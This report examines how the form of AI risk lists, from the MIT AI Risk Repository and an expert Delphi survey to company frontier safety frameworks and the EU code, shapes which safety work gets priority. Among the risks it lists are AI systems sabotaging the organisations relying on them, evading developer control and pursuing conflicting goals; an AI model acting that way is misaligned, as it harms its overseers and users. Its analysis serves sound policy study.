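# How the structure of AI risk lists affects which safety work gets priority

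## Three ways to set out the risks of AI

A risk enumeration is a document that sets out the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) one by one. Governments write them to decide what to regulate, AI companies to decide what to test before releasing a model, and researchers to map the field. They vary widely in length and form. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, covers eight. Some enumerations are lists, some are diagrams of causes and effects, and some are stories. Money, skilled people and regulators' time are scarce, so it matters which risks people address first, and that choice may depend partly on how the risks are set out.

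In this report, an entry is a single risk named in a list, and a category is a heading that groups several entries. Bengio and colleagues use three categories. Malicious use has four entries (criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks), malfunctions have two (unreliability and loss of control), and systemic risks have two (effects on the labour market and on human autonomy). The same category name can mean different things in different documents. For Bengio and colleagues, a systemic risk comes from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and societies. In the European Union's AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, including help with building a biological weapon.

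### Risk, hazard and harm

A harm is the damage that results when something goes wrong, such as deaths, financial losses or a blackout. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is usually defined as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and Bengio and colleagues adopt this definition. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes hazard from risk with the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard.

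With AI, the hazard is typically something a model can do or a flaw in how it works. AI companies mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize this practice in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, arguing that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves. To estimate the risk from a model's score on a hacking test, for example, an analyst also has to know who would use the capability, against what target, and with what result.

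The word "risk" has given specialists trouble for decades. The Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define it. After four years the committee gave up and advised authors to explain their own usage, as Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled. Kaplan and Garrick's own proposal was to treat risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gets a row in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

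R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common practice of defining risk as probability times damage, because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent mishap as the same thing. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths both give an expected toll of ten. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. This gives a curve that shows, for any level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

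Kaplan and Garrick also required that the table's rows not overlap, so that no event appears in two rows. Since nobody can think of everything, they added a last row for "other", with its own probability. This was their reply to critics of a large American study of reactor safety, who distrusted it because of the accidents its analysts had not imagined. They thought the analyst could estimate even that row's probability, starting from the fact that no such accident had yet happened. The table is meant to inform a decision, and they held that nobody can call a risk acceptable without knowing the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

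Their examples come mostly from nuclear power, where analysts could draw on years of plant operation. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI lacks such historical data, and that developers produce models by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of designing parts whose behaviour they understand. The question about likelihood is therefore the hardest of the three to answer for AI. Readers can still use all three as a checklist for what a document contains.

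### One blackout in three forms

Suppose that flawed AI-written code enters the software that controls a power grid and causes a blackout. This scenario is plausible. AI generated about half of the new code at Google by early 2026, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and large companies and government agencies are adopting similar tools.

In a flat list, entries stand side by side with no stated links between them. The blackout might take up one line:

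> Insecure AI-generated code in critical infrastructure. Possible impacts: loss of power, economic damage, injury.

Some lists of AI risks, including official ones, describe roughly what can happen and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises organisations that use AI in the systems that run physical infrastructure such as dams and waterworks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with partner agencies in several countries. Its table of risks, which is marked as not exhaustive, has columns for the risk, the impact and the mitigations, but none for likelihood. Kaplan and Garrick called a table of outcomes and damages without probabilities a hazard, as distinct from a risk.

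An author can always add scores to a flat list. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, as Touzet and colleagues note, scores its entries for both likelihood and impact. But a flat list, by definition, doesn't show how the risks are linked. CISA's table has one entry for errors in AI systems' alarms, which distract operators, and another for operators who come to depend on AI and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The table doesn't connect the two, although a false alarm is surely more dangerous in a control room where nobody can take over.

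A pathway model traces the steps from a hazard to a harm. For the blackout it might run:

1. A software vendor uses a coding model to write an update for grid-control software.
2. The new code mishandles sensor readings that arrive late.
3. The vendor's reviewers and tests miss the error.
4. Several grid operators install the update.
5. On a day of heavy demand a power line fails and readings lag, while the operators' screens still show a stable grid.
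6. Neighbouring lines overload and shut down in turn.
7. A region loses power, with deaths and economic losses.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reduces such chains to a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the steps as a flowchart. In this example, the hazard would be a model that writes plausible but faulty code, the event would be a control failure under load, and the consequence would be the blackout. Chin's flowcharts cover six catastrophic risks and don't include probabilities. Other pathway models do, and engineers have tools for estimating them, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks.

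Invented figures can illustrate the arithmetic of a simple chain. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 10 chance that an update contains a serious flaw, that reviewers miss 1 such flaw in 5, and that half of the missed flaws end up in a working grid. Conditions then expose an installed flaw 1 time in 10, and the resulting failure spreads 1 time in 10. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the analyst multiplies them and gets a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a blackout from this cause. Halving any one figure halves the result, so the analyst can compare the benefits of better code review and slower installation.

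With numbers attached, this chain covers all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, but it fills only one row of their table. An attack that exploits the same flaw needs its own chain, and so does a blackout that begins with an AI system's bad forecast of demand. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows one way for a risk to unfold, and that others may be just as plausible.

A scenario is a narrative of one possible future. *AI 2027*, a story of rapid AI progress, is a well-known example at book-like scale; the blackout needs only a paragraph:

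> It is January 2028. A grid-software vendor has halved its review team because a rival ships updates every week and a coding model writes most of the code. Eleven utilities install the latest version. On the coldest night of the winter, ice brings down a transmission line, sensor readings lag by forty seconds, and the screens in one control room show a healthy grid. By the time the shift supervisor stops trusting them, four more lines have tripped. The supervisor has never run the grid by hand, and the last colleague who had done so retired in 2026. Nine million people lose power, some of them for five days. On the second day, hospitals start to run short of generator fuel.

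Unlike the list and the chain, the story explains why the review failed (commercial pressure) and why nobody caught the failure in time (the loss of manual skill). It also describes what can happen and how bad it would be in far more detail. But it gives no probability, and its specifics (eleven utilities, forty seconds) are not predictions; they are there to make the events easy to picture.

The sources use "scenario" in two senses. Kaplan defines a scenario as a path from an initiating event to an end state, and Touzet and colleagues follow that usage when they call the mapping of causal steps "scenario building". Bengio and colleagues draw on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where the word means a possible future. From here on, "scenario" means a narrative and "pathway" means a step-by-step route to harm, whichever term the source uses.

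### How form could affect priorities

The way a document sets out AI risks could affect which safety work gets priority, because it can influence which risks are left out, how people divide their attention, what they can compare, and which risks get a team, a test or a legal duty.

Omission is the simplest of these. If nobody lists the blackout, probably nobody will be assigned to prevent it. Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. But each form has its own gaps. A catalogue can include the blackout but miss its link to lost manual skills, while a pathway model can trace one chain in detail and leave out another.

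The way a list groups risks affects how much attention each one gets. If a funder split a budget evenly across the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, malicious use would get a third of the money. If the funder split it evenly across the report's eight entries instead, malicious use would get half, even though the risks and the evidence about them would be the same. No sensible funder would follow either rule mechanically, but even a weaker tendency to follow the list's structure could shift a good deal of money.

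Someone choosing between safer coding tools and defences against engineered viruses would want estimates, in common units, of the likelihood and damage of the risk each addresses. A pathway model with numbers can supply these estimates, but only for the pathways somebody has modelled. A list without likelihoods doesn't provide them, so readers of two scenarios may end up comparing how gripping they are. Even good numbers may not settle the comparison, because, as Kaplan and Garrick conceded, two complete risk curves can differ without either being plainly larger.

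The way risks are named also affects who works on them and how. A risk register, the standard tool for tracking risks inside an organisation, records an owner and a mitigation plan for each entry, so how entries are split or merged helps to decide who is responsible for what. An entry that names a capability suggests a test of that capability, while one that describes a pathway suggests places to intervene. For the blackout, most of those interventions would fall to the vendor and the grid operators rather than the company that built the model.

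The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the clearest legal example of this approach. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. The chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must assess its model for all four and set thresholds for each, which are measurable tiers of capability at which the company has to act.

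A blackout caused by an accidental coding error does not fall under any of the four risks. Major accidents and risks to infrastructure appear only as examples for signatories to draw on when they compile further risks of their own, and the company then judges whether such a risk is systemic. If an attacker used a model to find the same flaw and cause the same blackout, it would come under cyber offence, and the company would have to treat the risk as systemic.

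All four routes might still have little effect, because lists may only record priorities that their authors already hold. A company with a biosecurity team, for example, would write an entry on biosecurity because it already has the team. In a small example of this, Chin chose three of the six risks because leading AI developers already test for the related capabilities. If this is the general pattern, rearranging the entries would not change the safety work.

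An experiment can test between the two hypotheses. If form matters in its own right, people who see the same risks arranged differently should judge them differently or divide money differently. Testing this in real institutions is harder, because it means finding work that began after a document named a risk and then ruling out other possible causes, such as an accident, a new law or a sudden advance in what models can do. Both hypotheses can also be true for different people. The European list may only record what its drafters already worried about, and still set the priorities of a company that signs the code.

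## The case for broad catalogues of risk

The European code requires companies to assess four risks. People who build broad catalogues worry about what such a short list leaves out. They also worry that two organisations can agree on a list and still mean different things by it.

Psychologists call it a "jingle-jangle fallacy" when people use one name for different things, or different names for the same thing. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, see the same confusion in writing about AI. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government watches its citizens. A risk plan may list both problems as "privacy", even though an engineer who fixes the leak does nothing about the surveillance.

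Slattery and colleagues sorted the contents of 74 published frameworks under 24 headings to see what existing lists omit. The average framework covered eight headings and the broadest covered 20. More than three-quarters of the frameworks covered the safety failures of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. A company that adopted one of these frameworks as its own list would therefore miss two-thirds of the headings on average. Some of those gaps are reasonable, since a framework for language models need not cover every kind of AI, but the company wouldn't know which gaps were deliberate.

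A long list also helps auditors, who can work through it item by item. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 headings as a checklist in design reviews, where the company would record how it has dealt with each one that applies. The same headings can be used to compare companies or laws. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the team has already mapped the risks covered in more than 1,000 governance documents.

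The evidence for this case comes from the AI field, but it only partly supports the case. Slattery and colleagues measured the gaps in other people's frameworks, but did not test whether a company that uses the catalogue overlooks fewer risks. They also did not test whether outsiders would file a new risk under the same heading, which a shared vocabulary requires, though they list this as future work.

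### How the MIT team built its repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They began in April 2024 by searching academic databases and preprint servers. Together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from each decision and moved the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped when no relevant documents seemed to be left, for example after 50 irrelevant ones in a row, leaving 9,343 documents unscreened.

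This shortcut nearly failed when the software ranked one of the four key papers the reviewers had picked in advance as a test several thousand places down. They switched to a different model, which brought it up within the first two documents. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74. Of these, 25 are peer-reviewed articles and most of the rest are preprints and reports.

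Five of the authors then copied out each risk in its original wording, with its category, subcategory, descriptions and page number, which gave 1,725 entries. The number of different ways in which AI could cause harm is surely far smaller, because a category such as "privacy risks" and a subcategory beneath it can each count as an entry, and a risk that appears in ten frameworks can enter the database ten times.

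To sort the entries, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas, and changed it wherever entries didn't fit. The commonest misfits concerned safety failures, security holes in AI systems, and competition or weak governance. After several rounds the team had seven domains (its name for categories), divided into 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 |
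| Privacy and security | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 |

The team classified 1,506 of the entries, or 87%. The others had too little detail or did not describe a risk; one read only "Governance - Regulation". A single person coded each entry and assigned any that fitted several subdomains to the most relevant one.

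In the blackout from the previous section, the faulty code belongs under "lack of capability or robustness", the operators who can no longer run the grid by hand under "overreliance and unsafe use", and the commercial pressure that shrank the review team under "competitive dynamics". The catalogue covers all of these causes, which is more than most single frameworks do, but it puts them in three different domains and doesn't connect them.

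### Who, why and when

The repository has a second set of headings, which Slattery and colleagues call a causal taxonomy, though it does not model causal pathways. Each entry gets one label for the entity that causes the risk (a human, an AI system or other), one for intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and one for timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). "Other" includes cases where the source is unclear or where humans and AI cause the risk together.

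The blackout would probably get the labels "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", and so would a chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine. Yet the two cases share no steps and almost no remedies. To trace the blackout, an analyst has to know that the reviewers missed the flaw before the operators installed the update, and what made each event more likely. The three labels don't record this. The taxonomy grew out of a 2016 taxonomy of "pathways to dangerous AI" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a pathway was also a combination of timing and cause.

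Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't capture how likely or severe risks are, or how they interact. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists Chin's flowcharts of catastrophic risks among the newly added frameworks. The database can hold the risks in those flowcharts but not the arrows between the steps.

The labels still show which kinds of risk authors have covered. Of the coded risks, 42% are attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, and intentional and unintentional causes account for 35% each. Far more of the risks arise after deployment (62%) than before it (13%). Slattery and colleagues suggest that this imbalance could lead people to overlook dangers during development, though they add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which a count of entries doesn't measure.

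### What official catalogues leave out

Governments have produced shorter catalogues, which differ in which risks they include. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes voluntary guidance for industry, published a profile of generative AI in 2024 that lists twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them. The risks range from confabulation, where a model confidently states something false, to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harmful bias, environmental impacts, data privacy and intellectual property each have an entry.

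The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright in its 2025 edition but dropped them in 2026. Bengio and colleagues note the earlier coverage in a footnote and explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The new edition also includes more specific forecasts and scenarios.

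The eight remaining entries therefore reflect a division of labour, not a finding by Bengio and colleagues that bias or environmental damage had become less serious. A minister's adviser who reads only the contents page could easily mistake the omission of these risks for such a finding.

Each list omits risks that the other includes. NIST's has no entry for loss of control or for effects on the labour market, and the 2026 report has both. Someone who relied on only one list would miss risks found in the other, which is the best practical argument for keeping a broader catalogue to check them against. This doesn't mean every document should be as broad. A report with eight entries has room to examine the evidence for each, which the repository doesn't do for its 1,725.

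### A ranking by 272 experts

A government can't use a catalogue without likelihoods to decide where to start. Several of the repository's makers tried to fill this gap in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the repository's 24 subdomains, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

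The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, together with written comments, and could change their own answers. A third round in November repeated the process, and 214 people completed all three. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The largest group came from universities, and only nine experts reported working at a frontier AI company.

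For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, had experts use the highest level where several types of harm were possible. They answered once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it.

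Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, which weights each level from 1 to 5 by its share of the points. These are the top five, with the average chance of catastrophe that the experts gave:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
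| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the group means very little. The experts also saw much danger in lower-ranked risks, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and none less than 5% even with mitigations.

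The ranking of risks also depends on the measure. Suppose two experts each divide 100 points among five severity levels, scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). One assigns 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20, and the other assigns 0, 5, 50, 40 and 5. Both distributions have a mean severity of 3.45, but the first expert assigns catastrophe four times the probability. Kaplan and Garrick criticized single-number measures of risk for losing this kind of information.

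The headline of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is misleading because the five risks are the top five by mean severity, not by chance of catastrophe. In the survey, AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the chance for false information, but did not make the list. Axios also wrote of a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, although a financial loss alone could qualify an outcome as catastrophic.

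Mitigations change the ranking again. Competitive dynamics falls from about 17% to 7%, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stay above 10%, along with three risks in the table. So the panel still rates one of the subjects that Bengio and colleagues left to others among the highest risks after mitigations, although only 34 of the experts said they knew enough to judge it. Readers can re-sort the answers by several of these measures in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings*.

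### Where the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, and individual experts differed by much more. Their typical expectations of harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, which for physical harm means up to 99 deaths, but they diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about dangerous capabilities, power centralisation, AI welfare and AI systems with conflicting goals, which have no historical rate to start from, than about risks such as cybercrime. On conflicting goals, some panellists expected rapid catastrophe if the problem occurred, while others thought it implausible with current designs.

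The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and put most of the responsibility on governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most matched it. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable".

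The survey also asked everyone to name up to three risks that concerned them most. Experts could choose risks outside their own fields and explain their choices, but they had to pick from the same 24 entries. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the experts, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

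Three of the five top concerns are also in the top five for severity, where two other risks to public information replace competitive dynamics and false information. Overreliance on AI has the widest reported gap, ranking eighth among concerns and 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may react to vivid risks outside their own expertise, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure well. A third possibility is that the questions measured different things. An expert could worry about overreliance because it is already widespread, even if it doesn't seem likely to kill a million people.

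### What a ranking of fixed entries can show

The survey is good evidence of what a large group of specialists believed in late 2025. They answered on a common scale after reading each other's arguments. The results show, for instance, that the group did not think one or two risks dwarfed all the others. A company whose plan ignores power centralisation or cyberattacks now has to explain why it disagrees with the specialists.

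The survey is weaker evidence of how likely the harms are. The panellists are specialists in AI risk without a known record of accurate forecasting, people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and each panellist rated only the risks in their own field. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is a wide margin.

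MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures into one overall probability, because the categories overlap and the risks may affect one another.

A fixed list also sets in advance which risks experts can compare. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf tool, so its high rank doesn't show which of the two worried the experts. Competitive dynamics is a different kind of entry from those around it in the table. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who worked on both the repository and the survey, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert who thinks racing between companies will lead to a cyberattack has to decide which entry to count the damage under.

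A rating scale can fail to capture a risk even when the list includes it. AI welfare was one of the 24 entries, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. The experts struggled to express the risk in terms of those areas. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main charts and warned that the low ratings do not mean the risk is unimportant.

Above all, ranking risks by severity does not show what to do about them. The Delphi survey did not cover which precautions work or what they cost. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research areas instead of risks, and scores each one by multiplying its importance by its tractability, for a maximum of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70, and tests of cyber capabilities scored 19.13. Six of the ten most promising areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. A funder could act on that list directly,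 but to use the Delphi ranking, they would first have to work out what could be done about risks such as competition between AI companies.

### Can a list ever be complete?

One objection to a catalogue is that nobody can list every risk of a technology that keeps changing. The repository has no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other", since it gives no probabilities. A long list may also create false confidence, because a manager who has checked 24 headings may feel that there are no other risks to look for.

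Slattery and colleagues reply that the repository is a "living database". They accept suggestions from the public, review them twice a year, and log each version. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, and the fourth, in December 2025, had more than 1,700. The newer sources include two taxonomies based on real incidents, which can expose risks that no theorist had listed. One covers 499 reported incidents with generative AI, and the other covers 135 incidents with chatbots.

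The rate of additions is a hint about how much is still missing. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 suggested frameworks and accepted 22. In the following nine months, it received 78 and accepted nine. Overlooked frameworks may be running out, or the later suggestions may have been less suitable. Those nine frameworks still added about 200 new entries, although many of these may be old risks under new names.

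The reply is a good answer to the charge that the catalogue will go out of date, but a weaker one for risks that are really new. The team accepts only documents in English that classify a broad range of risks, and excludes those about a single kind. A paper about a single new danger is therefore ineligible, and the danger can be added only after someone includes it in a wider framework and the team does its next review. It is sensible for a company to use the catalogue to check for known risks, and to look for new ones in incident reports and tests of its own models.

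Updating also takes staff and money. Slattery and colleagues concede that the repository depends on continued institutional support, and they promise to label it a static archive if the updates stop.

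## The case for short lists tied to thresholds

The argument for short lists tied to thresholds is that a list guides action only if it is short and every entry commits a company to act. A company that gave equal weight to all 24 headings of the MIT repository would have to test each new model for every one of them, decide which results were unacceptable, and prepare a response. Twelve leading AI companies have instead published frontier safety frameworks, which name a few severe risks and state what the company will do when a model reaches a given threshold.

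Unlike an entry in a catalogue, a duty tied to a threshold commits a company to act if a condition is met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such a duty as a pair of thresholds. If a measure of risk passes one, a measure of the company's safeguards has to pass the other. For example, if a model can give a science graduate serious help in making a biological weapon, the company has to show that its filters and security would stop that graduate from getting the help.

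Each rule takes staff time, which is the practical reason to have few of them. Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic tested its models every three months. It later moved to six months because it found that the schedule led teams to test often rather than well. A precise rule also makes a lapse visible. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late, which nobody could have detected if the policy had only promised to "monitor risks".

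Nobody has tested this argument by comparing similar companies with short and long lists. The evidence comes from the frameworks and from a threshold that Anthropic said it had met in November 2026.

### Which risks make the lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories". OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

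There are also two legal lists: the European code of practice, which specifies four risks, and SB 53, a 2025 California law that covers large developers of the most advanced models.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
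| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Research only | Yes, as an exploratory entry | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control | No |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Research only" marks areas that OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. All five lists include chemical and biological weapons, but otherwise they differ more than their similar formats suggest. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which all the others cover in some form.

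The lists differ partly because the companies choose risks differently. OpenAI includes a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable pathways to severe harm and asks what capabilities a model would need to complete them. Anthropic describes its list as the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and requires its periodic risk reports to explain how it chose them, but it has no comparable test for inclusion.

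Of the five, only the European code combines a fixed list with a duty to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The blackout caused by faulty AI-written code would not qualify, however many people died, because the model did none of these things.

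OpenAI and Anthropic set a much higher bar for severity than California's SB 53. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic focuses on existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and says it does not adopt the definition in SB 53, which it handles in separate documents. An AI-assisted chemical weapon attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not meet either company's standard.

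### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI has two levels for each tracked category. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is not much of a commitment, because the company doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Google DeepMind reviews a written argument for safety before it releases a model that has reached one of its levels. If the level concerns AI research, it also does this before large-scale use inside the company. A signatory of the European code may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

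In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic previously made the strictest promise, which was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

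That reasoning is plausible, but it weakens the argument for short lists. If a company's duty depends on what its rivals do, an outsider who knows that a model has reached a threshold can no longer predict what the company will do next. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk.

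### Who copied whom

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI later that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the European code and California's SB 53 appeared in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 clearly builds on them, since it requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

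The overlap in content is weaker evidence of copying, because legislators and companies consulted many of the same specialists, who had worried about engineered viruses and cyberattacks before either group wrote a list.

The European code may also have influenced companies' own lists. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final version of the code specified it. The timing is consistent with a response to the code but doesn't prove one. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept their own lists and written separate documents to satisfy the law, which leaves each with two lists. This matters for priorities because safety researchers may work from one list and compliance staff from the other.

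### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, reasoning that a model that speeds up AI development could bring on other dangers before anyone was ready for them. Under the current wording, the company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

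Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Because progress compounds, a company whose models used to improve ninefold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, would have to improve them 81-fold in a year to double its pace.

Anthropic needed several attempts to reach this definition. Readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether it referred to the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April the company specified the pace of progress. In July it excluded the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

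These details could shift the trigger by months or years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times. A threshold set at doubled productivity would presumably be crossed long before one set at doubled progress.

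The companies' thresholds for the same risk also differ. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The same rate of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold while falling between OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels.

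Measuring whether a model had crossed the threshold proved as hard as defining it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to establish without subjective judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the company's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, the risk report cited a survey about model use that had a small sample and coarse questions.

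By August the dispute was over a few hundredths in the estimated speed-up. Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

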